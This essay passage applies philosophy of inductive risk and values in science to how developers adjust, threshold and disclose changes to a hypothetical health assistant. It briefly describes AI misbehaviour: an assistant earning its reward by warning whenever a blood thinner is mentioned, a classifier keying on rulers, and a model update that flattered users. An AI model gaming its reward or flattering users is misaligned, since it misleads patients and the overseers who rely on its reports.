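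Mixed claims cause trouble for Douglas's ban on direct roles for values. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* starts from an apparent conflict between Douglas and Alexandrova. If overseers have to decide whether an answer harmed a patient, their view of what makes a life go well seems to be one of the reasons for their finding, as well as a guide to how much evidence they need. The ban is most plausible for claims such as "these drugs interact", whose meaning does not depend on such a view.

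There may also be no single rule that works. *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”* (2022) surveys fifty years of environmental and health policymaking and finds that disputes about illegitimate values took very different forms. It concludes that one set of criteria fixed in advance may not be the best approach. The same could be true of AI models, since an overseer who misstates a drug's risks and one who conceals a sponsor's influence act wrongly in different ways.

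### If every judgment involves values

Douglas exempts research whose errors have no foreseeable effects outside the field. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, argues that nothing is exempt, not even a plain observation. He discusses Ray Davis, who searched for solar neutrinos in the 1960s with a large tank of a chlorine compound in an abandoned mine. Davis could report marks on his instruments, argon atoms in the tank, neutrinos arriving at the Earth, or reactions inside the sun. Each of these reports would be more interesting than the one before it, but could also be wrong in more ways.

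Davis detected far fewer solar neutrinos than physicists had predicted. Physicists now attribute the shortfall to a change neutrinos undergo on their way to Earth, so a claim about reactions in the sun would have been riskier than it seemed. Magnus argues that Davis could not have used a purely epistemic rule to decide how to balance a claim's interest against its risk of error. A health assistant that reads a blood test has a similar choice. It can report the number, say that the patient's blood is clotting slowly, or warn her that she is in danger of bleeding.

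If Magnus is right that every judgment involves values, learning that an adjustment involves them seems to be of little use. Magnus reports in *The scope and force of epistemic risk* that the philosopher Joyce Havstad raised this worry. She wanted to find the very risky decisions that scientists make without considering ethics, even though they badly need to, and an argument that covers every judgment does not pick those decisions out.

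Magnus answers that values are always present but do not always matter in practice. They matter when people's values lead them to different conclusions, when people disagree about whether anything serious is at stake, or when someone's conclusion does not fit her own values. They also matter when one of these problems would arise if people had the values they ought to have. He adds that judging little to be at stake is itself a value judgment, so a lack of practical importance does not make a conclusion value-free.

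Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), is more skeptical. He thinks the claim that every scientific choice is fundamentally uncertain is "either trivial or false". For example, scientists have no serious doubt that greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance affect the climate, but they are seriously unsure how to represent clouds in a climate model. Dressel also interprets the value-free ideal as covering only value judgments that significantly affect a result, for instance by turning an acceptance into a rejection. On this approach, overseers can ask how much a decision depends on values, not only whether it does.

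It can also be unclear whose values a judgment reflects. Magnus (2021) describes a hospital technician who follows standard procedures without knowing what trade-offs they contain. Somebody else made those trade-offs, perhaps long ago, and they persist in the procedure, an effect Per Wikman-Svahn calls *value inertia*. In hurried commercial software, the trade-offs may reflect nobody's values. Suppose an overseer inherits a threshold of 0.9 from a team that chose it for questions about cough remedies, and the assistant now applies it to blood thinners. Examining her motives would reveal little, so it would be more useful to compare the threshold with what today's patients would accept.

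Magnus does not expect people to examine every such trade-off. To do so, they would need further beliefs about the advantages and disadvantages of each belief, and would have to examine those too, without end. He thinks of the trade-off as a standard for judging beliefs, not as a procedure to follow each time they form one.

### A range of thresholds

The threshold formula suggests a more limited test. None of these philosophers proposes it in numerical form, so the version below is inferred from the formula. *Mitigating epistemic risk* (2021) comes closest, remarking that the evidence is sometimes so overwhelming that any plausible values would lead to the same judgment.

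People disagree about B and C, so the formula gives them different thresholds. Suppose everyone affected by the assistant's answers thinks a wrong answer is between 1 and 99 times as bad as a right one is good. Their thresholds then lie between 0.5 and 0.99. Everyone would have the assistant assert a claim if its probability were above 0.99, and nobody would if it were below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.99, the decision depends on whose values the overseers adopt.

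Suppose the assistant tells patients that an antibiotic is dangerous to take with a common painkiller, and the pharmacists find evidence that the combination is safe. If this evidence makes safety 99.8 percent probable, the correction passes for everyone in the group, and the overseers do not need to decide who is right about the relative harm of mistakes. If it makes safety 92 percent probable, the correction does not pass for everyone, because people who think a wrong answer is more than 11.5 times as bad as a right answer is good would want the assistant to say it is unsure.

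Even then, the group can agree on part of the change. The old statement that the combination is dangerous now has only an 8 percent chance of being true, so if the same thresholds apply to it, nobody would keep it. They disagree only about whether to replace it with "safe" or with "I'm not sure, so ask a pharmacist". The company could describe withdrawing the old statement as a correction for this group and adding the new assurance as a value choice.

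The test can also sort the 100 draft answers from the earlier example.

| Drafts | Probability of being right | Who would show them to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.995 | Everyone in the group |
| 30 | 0.92 | People who think a wrong answer is less than 11.5 times as bad as a right one is good |
| 20 | 0.70 | People who think it is less than about 2.3 times as bad |
| 10 | 0.40 | Nobody in the group |

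Half of the drafts need no decision about values within this group, so the overseers can concentrate on the other 50. This partly addresses Havstad's worry, because the test picks out particular answers to discuss even if every answer involves values in principle.

The verdicts depend on how reliable the probabilities are. *Mitigating epistemic risk* warns that judging the evidence to be overwhelming is a separate judgment with its own risks, which the philosopher Gabriele Contessa calls "the problem of second-order inductive risk". Suppose the figure of 99.8 percent comes from 1,000 similar claims, of which 2 turned out to be wrong. The pharmacists can then be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.63 percent, which is some way under the 1 percent that the strictest patients would tolerate. With 1 error in 500 claims, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper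 limit would be about 0.95 percent, barely under what those patients would tolerate. Someone also has to decide whether 95 percent confidence is enough. The paper concedes that this regress of judgments has to stop somewhere, but a wide margin makes it less likely that the stopping point affects the result.

### What the range test misses

A correction that passes is neutral only for the people whose thresholds were considered. If a patient with a severe bleeding disorder thinks a false "safe" is 999 times as bad as a true one is good, her threshold is 0.999, and a correction with a probability of 0.998 no longer passes once she is included. If the company had asked only healthy adults with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, even the correction at 0.92 would have passed.

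The overseers cannot avoid this problem by including everybody. Someone who demands near certainty before believing anything a drug company has published could block almost every correction, and leaving her out requires judging her demand unreasonable. Dressel discusses a similar difficulty when he considers whether scientists could rely only on uncontroversial values. In Rudner's example of the first atomic bomb, nobody wanted an uncontrollable chain reaction, but people disagreed about whether building the bomb was good. Dressel also warns that scientists may assume agreement where there is none. Surveys can reduce this danger, but choosing whom to ask again involves inductive risk.

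The test does not work for claims that mix facts and values. A claim that an answer was "harmful" with probability 0.998 passes only for people who accept the same definition of harm. The test also applies only to individual claims, not to the side effects that training on them can have on the rest of a model's behavior.

Overseers could favor one side even if every correction they made passed the test. Suppose the assistant makes 100 clear mistakes about a tax on sugary drinks, 50 exaggerating its benefits and 50 understating them. An overseer who supports the tax fixes only the understatements. The evidence for each correction exceeds every threshold, but the remaining mistakes all favor the tax. Her choice of what to correct is a value choice, and people can see it only by looking at all the known errors.

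### Five adjustments

Rudner, Jeffrey, Betz and Douglas wrote about scientists, so the verdicts below extend their arguments to new cases. Jeffrey and Betz share a column because both want scientists to leave practical value judgments to others, though they recommend different ways to do this.

| Adjustment | Rudner | Jeffrey and Betz | Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating an outdated fact | Involves a value judgment, because someone decides that the evidence is sufficient | Epistemic correction | Values play an indirect role, but matter little when error is very unlikely |
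| Raising the threshold | Value choice that the overseer cannot avoid | Value choice that the overseer should leave to users | Value choice, legitimate if the reason is the harm of mistakes |
| Reducing flattery | Value judgment about any false claims; his argument does not cover tone | Correction of false claims; value choice about tone | Only an indirect role in judging claims; a direct role is acceptable for tone |
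| Balancing political answers | Value judgment about factual claims; his argument does not cover how much space each side gets | Report the evidence and leave the political judgment to citizens | Only an indirect role for factual claims; a direct role is acceptable for the space each side gets |
| Withholding a true but dangerous answer | Value choice outside his argument, which concerns mistakes | Value choice about action, not about the finding | Direct role, acceptable for withholding the answer but not for denying the fact |

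*Updating an outdated fact.* Suppose a regulator has halved the maximum dose of a medicine and the assistant still gives the old figure. All four philosophers would want the model to give the new figure and differ only about how to describe the change. Rudner would say an overseer has decided that the regulator's notice is good enough evidence. Jeffrey would have her raise the probability of the new figure without accepting it, while Betz would let her state it plainly because nobody can reasonably doubt it. Whether the regulator chose a sensible dose is a separate question that depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

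*Raising the threshold.* Here the disagreement affects what patients read. Rudner and Douglas would have the overseers choose a threshold responsibly, while Jeffrey would have the assistant state a probability and let each patient decide. John (2019) gives a reason to take Jeffrey's side seriously in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, where he uses "epistemic risk misalignment" for cases in which scientists handle the risk of error by values their audience does not share. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, he argues that the argument from inductive risk concerns scientists' duties when they communicate, and does not apply when they address the public. An assistant built for one hospital ward could perhaps use a threshold its doctors have agreed on. An assistant that anyone can use is closer to public communication, so its overseers have less reason to assume shared values.

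*Reducing flattery.* Suppose the assistant tells a patient that her plan to treat a kidney infection with cranberry juice is safe, and praises her courage. Removing the word "safe" changes a factual claim, and the evidence against that claim would meet any reasonable threshold. Removing the praise does not require anyone to accept or reject a hypothesis, so Rudner's argument does not apply. On Douglas's account, the overseers may choose a less flattering tone simply because they think it is better for patients. But tone and fact are hard to separate here, because the patient may take the praise as a sign that her plan will work. The praise would then contribute to a false belief without stating anything false.

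*Balancing political answers.* Suppose the evidence makes it 92 percent probable that the drinks tax would reduce diabetes. An overseer who opposes such taxes may sincerely think that imposing a useless one would be a grave mistake, and so require 95 percent before the assistant asserts the benefit. An overseer who supports the tax may accept 80 percent. Both use their politics only to set the standard of evidence, an indirect role that Douglas's rule permits, yet the assistant would assert the benefit only under the second overseer. Dressel describes the general worry that scientists who use their own values in this way restrict other people's choices without their consent. Jeffrey's solution works well here because both overseers could let the assistant report the 92 percent probability.

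*Withholding a true but dangerous answer.* Suppose someone asks the assistant how to make a poison from household chemicals, and it knows the correct instructions. The harm would come from a right answer, so better evidence gives the overseers no reason to allow the answer. In the threshold formula, B becomes negative once it includes the harm to other people. If a wrong answer does no good either, answering has a negative expected value at every probability. Magnus counts the consequences of being right, so on that view this is an extreme case of the usual weighing, whereas Richards would no longer treat it as a matter of inductive risk. Douglas would let the danger play a direct role when the overseers decide what to do with the knowledge, so the assistant may refuse to answer. But it may not claim that the chemicals are harmless when mixed, because the danger of a fact is not evidence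 against it.

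## What developers should disclose about a change

Outsiders can apply Douglas's rule, or the test based on a range of thresholds, only if they know what the overseers knew and decided. A patient who reads only that a company has fixed errors in its health assistant cannot tell how strong the evidence was, how the company weighed missed interactions against needless warnings, or which answers it counted as wrong. The philosophers' views have different implications for how much of this the company should publish.

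### Four change notes for one adjustment

The imaginary company's retraining on drug interactions, which included an instruction to warn when in doubt, cut missed interactions from 20 to 5 per 1,000 test pairs and raised needless warnings from 50 to 140. The company's announcement was one sentence long:

> We have fixed errors in the assistant's answers about drug interactions.

None of the philosophers wrote about change notes for AI models, so the notes below extend their arguments, and the figures in them are invented. Jeffrey would have objected to the instruction to warn when in doubt, because it makes a decision that belongs to patients and doctors. He would have the company publish only its corrected probabilities and the evidence for them:

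> The assistant now states how likely two medicines are to interact dangerously. For warfarin and drug X, we have lowered the figure from 30 to 5 percent because of two new trials. We checked 1,800 pairs that the assistant rates at about 5 percent risk, and 94 of them were dangerous. We do not recommend a risk level at which to stop a medicine.

Betz would add that the company should retreat to weaker claims where it cannot justify a probability:

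> If drug Y acts in patients as older drugs of its type do, between 2 and 8 percent of people who take it with warfarin will have a serious bleed. We cannot give a single figure because, although drug Y slows clotting in laboratory tests, no trial has combined it with warfarin.

A pharmacist can check both notes without knowing what the company cares about. But the notes are enough only if the assistant reports probabilities and leaves the verdict to the user. If it still tells patients "safe" or "not safe", the notes leave out that it now gives 90 more needless warnings.

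Rudner wanted the value judgments themselves. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, he wrote that objectivity requires precision about "what value judgments are being and might have been made in a given inquiry". Scientists who make such judgments "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control, in his view. The company would therefore publish how it weighed the two mistakes and what a different weighting would have implied:

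> The assistant now warns you about taking two medicines together if it estimates the chance of a dangerous interaction at more than 1 in 11. We chose this level because we think a missed interaction is ten times as bad as a needless warning. On 1,000 test pairs, missed interactions fell from 20 to 5, and needless warnings rose from 50 to 140. If you think a missed interaction is less than six times as bad as a needless warning, the old version was better for you.

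Rudner also wanted scientists to establish which value judgments they *ought* to make. He thought this would take a science of ethics, which might not be well under way for generations. A company cannot wait that long, but it can also disclose its reasons for choosing ten instead of three, so patients can criticize them.

Douglas's argument extends to choices the company made before it had any error counts to weigh. A note based on her view would keep everything in Rudner's and add the choice of test, the labels and the interpretation:

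> We tested medicines that patients often ask about, so we know less about rare ones. We called a pair dangerous only if our reference database rated the interaction as major. If we had included moderate interactions, the new version would have missed 45 interactions instead of 5 and given 40 needless warnings instead of 140. Three pharmacists marked every answer and disagreed about 62. We think the remaining mistakes come from gaps in the assistant's knowledge, but we have not tested this.

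The assistant's 1,000 answers are the same under both definitions of "dangerous". It warned against 100 pairs with moderate interactions and cleared another 40. Under the narrow definition, the 100 warnings are needless and the 40 clearances are correct. Under the wide definition, the warnings are correct and the clearances are wrong. Someone who read only Rudner's note might conclude that the assistant had become too cautious, while someone who also read Douglas's might think it was not cautious enough.

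### Whether openness lowers warranted trust

Patients may misread an honest note. Someone who expects medical advice to be free of value judgments could take "we think a missed interaction is ten times as bad" as an admission of bias and stop using an assistant that has become better at catching dangerous drug combinations.

John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, uses a similar worry about climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. Moore (2018) reconstructs his reasoning in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*. A person who relies on experts assumes that she should accept claims that meet scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for experts' claims to meet them. Climate skeptics typically dispute only the second assumption. Many people judge institutions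 by what John calls a "folk philosophy of science", which is far from how scientists really work, so seeing how they work can make sound research seem corrupt.

John's main example is climate scientists' emails that became public in 2009. One scientist wrote about using a "trick" to "hide the decline" and, in another email, about keeping papers out of an IPCC report. Eight investigations followed. Moore concludes that the emails revealed nothing like fraud and that most of the controversy came from lay people misreading private conversations between scientists.

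As Moore describes it, John would allow experts to "well-lead" the public, guiding people to the best-supported beliefs even if that means glossing over uncertainties. John himself says scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which is roughly asserting something because it would be useful for others to believe it. John's view might permit the company to keep quiet about its ten-to-one weighting. It would not excuse the one-line announcement if patients took it to mean that the assistant now makes fewer mistakes, because the total number of mistakes rose from 70 to 145.

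Moore objects that well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it and already trusts the experts. He compares it to withholding cancer diagnoses from patients, which about 90 percent of doctors in a 1961 survey preferred to do. Experts the public already distrusts can make things worse by concealing more. AI companies are often in this position, so the comparison with a trusted family doctor may not fit them.

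He also points out that people rarely judge experts without help from *trust proxies*, such as elected representatives, journalists and campaign groups, who have the time to learn what good practice is. During the AIDS epidemic, activists from the group ACT UP studied clinical trials closely enough to challenge how researchers ran them. Few patients would read the whole of Douglas's note, but a patients' organization could read it for them and complain if the definition of "dangerous" seemed too narrow. The company could then give patients a two-sentence summary and publish the full note for people who want to check it.

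Another alternative to full disclosure is to judge experts by their results. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argues that fund managers do worse when clients ask them to explain their strategy than when clients look only at returns, because the managers start doing what clients consider sensible. The company could likewise publish its error rates and keep its methods private. But clients agree on what a return is, whereas the number of missed interactions is 5 or 45 depending on the definition, so patients need at least the labeling rules to judge the assistant by its results.

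Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argue that hiding values may itself damage public trust. They discuss a dispute over proposed European rules for chemicals that interfere with hormones. Eighteen journal editors attacked the rules as unscientific, and an investigation later found that 17 of them had ties to regulated industries. Forty-one scientists replied that science and policy must not mix, yet they also considered it reasonable to assume that harm in animals is evidence of harm in people. Elliott and Resnik point out that this assumption involves a value judgment too. If regulators waited for human studies, they would raise fewer false alarms but leave people exposed in the meantime.

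They recommend that scientists state the values they know have influenced their work, release their data, and acknowledge other plausible interpretations and how widely colleagues hold them. Their case also suggests a practical reason to do this early. Other people may discover undisclosed interests and values anyway, and then object to the concealment as well. A company that announces only that it has fixed errors takes the same risk, because customers can count the warnings in the model's responses and notice a change the company didn't disclose.

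Defenders of openness can also reply that John's approach might protect mistaken trust. If a patient trusts the assistant because she wrongly believes that no value judgment went into its answers, a change note might weaken her trust, but it would not take away a good reason for it. This reply is weaker in an emergency, when a patient who loses confidence may be hurt before anyone can explain to her how medical evidence works.

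### Experiments on scientists who state their values

Whether disclosure lowers trust is partly an empirical question. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, ran two online experiments with 494 and 482 US adults. Participants read about a fictional scientist who studies BPA, a chemical in many plastics, and saw the last slide of one of his talks. In some versions of the slide, he stated that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, and in others he stated no priority. In one experiment he concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not, and in the other he recommended either stronger or weaker regulation.

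Participants then rated him on two scales from 1 to 7. One measured their general impression of him, including how competent and honest he seemed, and the other measured how much they trusted him to do things like report all sides of the research fairly. The table shows the average change in ratings when he stated a priority.

| What Spence did | Priority he stated | General impression | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
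| Assessed the science | Economic growth | −0.75 | −0.89 |
| Assessed the science | Public health | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| Recommended a policy | Economic growth | −0.55 | −1.05 |
| Recommended a policy | Public health | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |

Stating a priority did not significantly raise the scientist's ratings in any subgroup, even among people who shared it. How much trust he lost also depended on whether his conclusion matched his values. Among people who favored public health, stating that priority lowered trust by 0.92 points when he found BPA harmful, but by only 0.19 points when he found it harmless, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Elliott and colleagues suggest that people suspect a scientist of reaching the conclusion he wanted. They call their results exploratory because some subgroups had fewer than 100 members and all participants came from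 a website for paid tasks.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 people and an established 14-item scale of trustworthiness. Stating a priority lowered Spence's rating by 0.12 points, which is not a clear drop because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. When they applied the same analysis to the original data, the loss was 0.52. That difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Hicks and Lobato suggest that by 2021 the pandemic had made people used to hearing scientists speak up for public health.

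The average also combines different results for the two priorities. Participants rated Spence about 0.6 points higher when he named public health than when he named economic growth, and whether they shared his priority made no clear difference. The published figures imply that naming growth put him about 0.4 points below a scientist who stated no priority, while naming health put him about 0.2 points above, although the researchers did not test these two comparisons separately. His conclusion had a larger effect than either statement, with ratings about one point higher when he found BPA harmful than when he found it harmless. The sample contained more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so the results may not hold for the whole country.

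These experiments are only indirect evidence about change notes. Spence stated a general political priority without explaining how it had affected his conclusion, and viewers couldn't tell from his slide what a different priority would have implied. Rudner's note would give patients that information. Patients might still dislike the note, but the experiments did not test this kind of disclosure.

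The results suggest that people's reactions depend on which value a speaker discloses. Patients might accept a company that warns more often because it fears hemorrhages. They might turn, with good reason, against one that admits it reduced warnings to keep customers. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a similar pattern, in which openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. Its remedy is to teach people that science is fallible rather than to hide the bad news.

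A developer could also disclose values selectively to make a good impression. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* tested a story in which a medical scientist explains the values that led him to develop AI for diagnosis. It recommends that scientists share altruistic motives instead of credentials or ambitions. A company could follow this advice without mentioning any trade-offs, so a statement of good intentions can't replace a change note.

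### Effects that nobody chose

Even a company that hides nothing may fail to disclose what patients need to know. Dung draws on the philosopher Rune Nyrup, who in 2022 distinguished two kinds of transparency about values. *Retrospective* transparency means disclosing the values that influenced a decision, and *prospective* transparency means disclosing how the decision will affect things people care about. Both require that developers can put the information into words, that they make it available to the right people, and that those people can understand it.

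Nyrup argues that retrospective transparency works best when designers turn a vague goal into something a computer can measure. If overseers define a harmful answer as one that leads to a hospital admission, they can explain why they chose that measure and what it leaves out.

Disclosing motives works less well for errors that come from the data. Designers of one health program used past spending to measure how much care patients needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. This could happen without anyone preferring white patients, and an honest list of the designers' motives would not have revealed it.

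Retrospective transparency fails most clearly when a model meets its formal goal in a way nobody intended. Nyrup mentions a program for classifying skin lesions that learned to associate rulers with cancer, because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside malignant lesions in the training photographs. The health assistant might earn its reward for catching interactions by giving a warning whenever a question mentions a blood thinner. The retraining that made it less willing to support patients' choices is another example, since the overseers intended only to correct facts.

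Developers therefore also need to publish measured effects, including effects on subjects the adjustment did not target. For that retraining, the most useful finding in a change note might be that the assistant now supports patients who would accept a higher risk to avoid a side effect in only 40 of 100 test conversations, down from 60. But developers can report only the effects they thought to measure, which is one reason to let outsiders run their own tests.

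Dung's more selective proposal for alignment research is that researchers should state the few value assumptions that are important and disputed, and examine which of their results would change under different ones. In the drug example, the definition of "dangerous" clearly belongs in the note, because changing it raises the number of missed interactions from 5 to 45. The choice between two phrasings of a test question belongs there only if it changes the result.

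Dung also warns against statements too general to reveal any disagreement. A 2023 survey of alignment research, for example, defines ethical AI in terms of "universally acknowledged norms and values". Nobody can object to this, but a developer can't use it to decide how to weigh a missed hemorrhage against a needless warning. Disclosure also doesn't make a bad value judgment better. In Dung's view, it lets readers decide whether to accept the judgment, but someone still has to examine whether it is reasonable.

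### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents about how their models should behave, and parts of them resemble Rudner's note. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. But it gives only a ranking, so a patient cannot tell whether a model will answer a question about her medicines when it is 60 percent sure or only when it is 99 percent sure.

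Anthropic gives more reasons in Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight of AI when this conflicts with its other values, because training is imperfect and may produce a model with bad values that nobody has noticed. The constitution also comes close to stating thresholds. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of the people making them could use the answer to harm others. It should help with other requests even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large. This matches Rudner's point that the standard should depend on how serious a mistake would be. But Anthropic leaves it largely to Claude's judgment where a particular request falls, so readers don't learn which threshold applies to it.

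These documents describe intended behavior, and a model can change without any change to its specification. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec online, so anyone can compare them. The February 2025 version already included a rule against flattering users, but two months later OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter them. Comparing versions of the document would not have revealed that change.

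OpenAI's later explanation of that failure was much closer to Douglas's note, because the company described which tests it had run and how it had weighed conflicting results. But it did not disclose how heavily it had weighted the new reward signal, and users got the explanation only after receiving flattering responses from the updated model.

The two companies' reports on political bias are better examples of how to disclose measurement, because they explain what counted as bias and how the grading worked. A critic can use these details to argue that a company measured the wrong thing, as she could with the definition of "dangerous" in Douglas's note.

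Information about human feedback is harder to use in this way. OpenAI's figures on the physicians who commented on its health answers cover how much work they did, but not how many unnecessary appointments they would accept to prevent one missed illness, which is the figure Rudner would ask for.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. If they publish every test question, later models may train on the questions and score well without having improved. If they publish exactly what triggers a safety filter, people can learn to evade it. Neither reason applies to the weighting behind a drug warning. A patient who learns that the company considers a missed interaction ten times as bad as a needless warning can use this to decide how seriously to take the next warning.

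## Who may make the value choices

Suppose the company with the health assistant tells patients that it treats a missed drug interaction as ten times as bad as a needless warning. Patients can then judge the policy, but they can still ask why the company's figure should apply to them. That question is about *legitimacy*, the right to decide for other people, which a company does not gain by disclosing its choices.

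Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that disclosing value choices often fails even to give people a reason for trust. His example is the Global Burden of Disease study of 1996, which attributed 10.5 percent of the world's burden of disease to psychiatric conditions. The study gave less weight to future health losses and more to losses in the middle years of life. Without these two value judgments, the figure drops to 5.6 percent. Schroeder has identified more than ten value choices that affected the study's results, and he thinks a lay reader could hardly work out how they interact. A reader who learns that values influenced a result, but not how, has mainly received a warning, and even a reader who understands the influence may find the values alien to her own.

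The right to decide matters most when the people affected disagree. Suppose the assistant gives calibrated estimates of the risk that two medicines interact dangerously. Among 1,000 pairs, it estimates the risk at 0.5 percent for 600 pairs, 2 percent for 200, 8 percent for 100, 15 percent for 60 and 60 percent for 40, so about 48 pairs are dangerous. Doctors want the assistant to warn patients only when the risk is above 20 percent, because they see patients ignore frequent warnings or stop taking medicines they need. Most patients want to hear about any risk above 5 percent. The company's lawyers prefer a threshold of 1 percent, because an injured patient who received no warning might sue.

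| Who prefers the level | Warns above | Implied harm of a missed interaction, in needless warnings | Dangerous pairs missed | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| Most patients | 5% | 19 | 7 | 159 |
| The company | 1% | 99 | 3 | 355 |

Philosophers who write about inductive risk have defended four views on who may make the value choices: the expert, the person who uses the information, the public or the profession.

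### The expert's conscience

Douglas holds that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty not to be reckless or negligent. Because people treat what scientists say as authoritative, scientists have to consider what will happen if they are wrong. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who works on the assistant would choose the warning level she is prepared to answer for.

Someone can be responsible for a choice without having the right to impose it. A surgeon is responsible for an operation but still needs the patient's consent. *Public Trust in Science* (Boulicault and Schroeder, 2021) describes a scientist who dreads the loss of wild bees and so needs to be only 90 percent sure before announcing that an insecticide harms them. Someone more worried about failed harvests might want near-certainty, and could reasonably distrust her announcement while admitting that she knows far more about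 bees. A patient could likewise trust a pharmacist's knowledge of medicines but reject how she weighs the risks.

Douglas partly accepts this, since she advises people not to rely on an expert if they reject how that expert weighs the risks. Patients can follow this advice with doctors, whom they can question and replace. The advice helps people less with an AI assistant, because somebody they will never meet chose its warning level.

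Experts still need to use their own conscience where no other authority has ruled. A pharmacist who learns that a batch of pills is contaminated should not wait for a survey before she changes the assistant's answers. She also marks thousands of borderline answers, and no public body will rule on each one.

### The person who asks

Jeffrey would leave the choice to the people who act on the probabilities. Douglas reports that the philosopher Ernan McMullin took a similar view in 1982, arguing that those who apply a theory should judge how good or bad the outcomes would be. In medicine, this fits the principle that a competent adult may accept or refuse treatment. The assistant could ask each patient how much risk she is willing to take. A patient who chose the 1 percent level would get warnings about 400 of the 1,000 pairs, and one who chose 20 percent would get warnings about 40.

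Schroeder favors public values, but one of his examples supports using the user's own. He imagines that a study based on the public's values finds a pesticide safe, and that Sally is far more afraid of health risks than her fellow citizens. Schroeder thinks Sally should accept the study as a basis for law, but may reasonably want a stricter one before she uses the pesticide in her own garden. Deciding whether to take a pill is more like Sally's decision about her garden than like making a law. Schroeder also grants that it would in one sense be better to give everyone science tailored to their values, and his main objection is that this is impractical. Software removes much of that difficulty for warning levels, because a program can apply any level to the same probability. Patients cannot as easily choose for themselves how a model is trained, such as which answers are rewarded.

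Value choices are harder to leave to the user when they could harm other people. Suppose two medicines have an 8 percent chance of making a school-bus driver dangerously drowsy, and she has told the AI to warn her only about risks of at least 30 percent because she finds warnings annoying. The children on the bus share the risk but had no say in the setting. A daughter who asks about her father's medicines may also accept risks for him that he would refuse.

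A defender of user choice could limit it to risks that fall only on the user. The assistant would follow the driver's setting for a stomach bleed but ignore it for drowsiness, which could also endanger other people on the road. This division is reasonable, but someone other than the driver has to decide which risks are shared and choose the level for them. Someone also has to choose a default for the many patients who will never open the settings.

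### The public

Betz defends the value-free ideal partly because he wants elected institutions, rather than a few experts, to set a society's goals. Governments base decisions on scientific findings, so experts who build their own values into those findings also gain influence over the goals. He argues similarly that a person cannot fully make her own decisions in private life if someone else's moral values are built into the facts she relies on.

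Hicks (2023) summarizes a version of the political argument that the philosopher Lusk reconstructed in 2021. It has two premises:

- No set of non-epistemic values should have an undue influence on the coercive decisions of a democracy.
- If such values help to justify the factual basis of a decision, they have an undue influence on it.

Non-epistemic values should therefore not help to justify the factual basis. *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal* attributes to W. E. B. Du Bois the related argument that value-free science keeps the public's trust and lets the people best placed to use information use it.

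This argument gives overseers a good reason to leave their values out where they can, but no guidance for cases where they can't, such as when they must set a default warning level. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers work out several policy packages, each serving different social goals, without committing to any. The overseers could similarly prepare three versions of the assistant, but someone would still have to decide which one patients get first.

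Schroeder proposes that scientists use the public's values wherever they cannot avoid using some. In effect, he rejects the second premise, because values that citizens chose through a fair procedure do not have an *undue* influence. The procedure could be a survey, a referendum or a meeting where citizens study and debate the question. Scientists would base their main results on the outcome and could add a second analysis based on other values. Schroeder would first remove values that conflict with equal citizenship, such as racist ones, and correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes. For example, if patients wanted warnings above 5 percent only because they believed that needless warnings never hurt anyone, the company would have to tell them about the strokes that follow when people stop taking blood thinners.

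Schroeder argues that an outvoted patient should accept the result because her values went into the procedure along with everyone else's, as they do in an election. Le Bihan (2023), in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, replies that democratic values will not secure trust where a society is polarized or marginalizes some of its members. Suppose half of all patients want warnings when a risk is above 1 percent and the other half only when it is above 20 percent. An average of 10.5 percent would suit hardly anyone. Patients with rare bleeding disorders might also lose every vote.

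Schroeder partly answers both problems. He would treat a public split into two camps as having two sets of values, so the company could offer two settings. He also thinks democratic principles sometimes require giving extra weight to groups that society has excluded. But he concedes that some people will lose regularly and have to look for a second analysis that fits their values. He leaves open which public should count when research matters in many countries, a question the company would face as soon as it offered the assistant abroad.

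### The profession's shared rules

Levi thought in 1960 that science could stay trustworthy even if values affected its standards of evidence, as long as every scientist had to use the same standards. Torsten Wilholt developed this into an account of trust based on shared conventions. He argues that researchers can rarely guess one another's value judgments and that checking them would take too long. Boulicault and Schroeder cite his example of an article with 2,926 authors about a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. If all of them follow the same rules, each can rely on the others' results without checking their values. Shared rules also prevent a scientist with a political or financial interest from choosing a standard that suits her.

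A pharmacists' association could make a rule of this kind and require every health assistant to warn above 10 percent. In the example, this would leave 15 dangerous pairs without a warning and produce 67 needless warnings. Patients would get the same warnings from every company, and no company could attract customers by warning less. Wilholt sees a convention as an implicit compromise about how much correct results are worth and how bad mistakes are. But researchers, or here pharmacists, make that compromise, and patients may have had no part in it. Boulicault and Schroeder read him as accepting any convention within a certain range, and observe that he says little about how to find the range.

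John proposes a fixed, very high standard of certainty for what scientists assert in public. Scientists who address the public don't know who is listening or how much certainty each listener wants. If they assert only what would satisfy nearly everyone, a listener can accept their claims without studying their methods. Unlike Schroeder's standard, John's would stay the same from topic to topic, so people would always know what a scientific assertion means.

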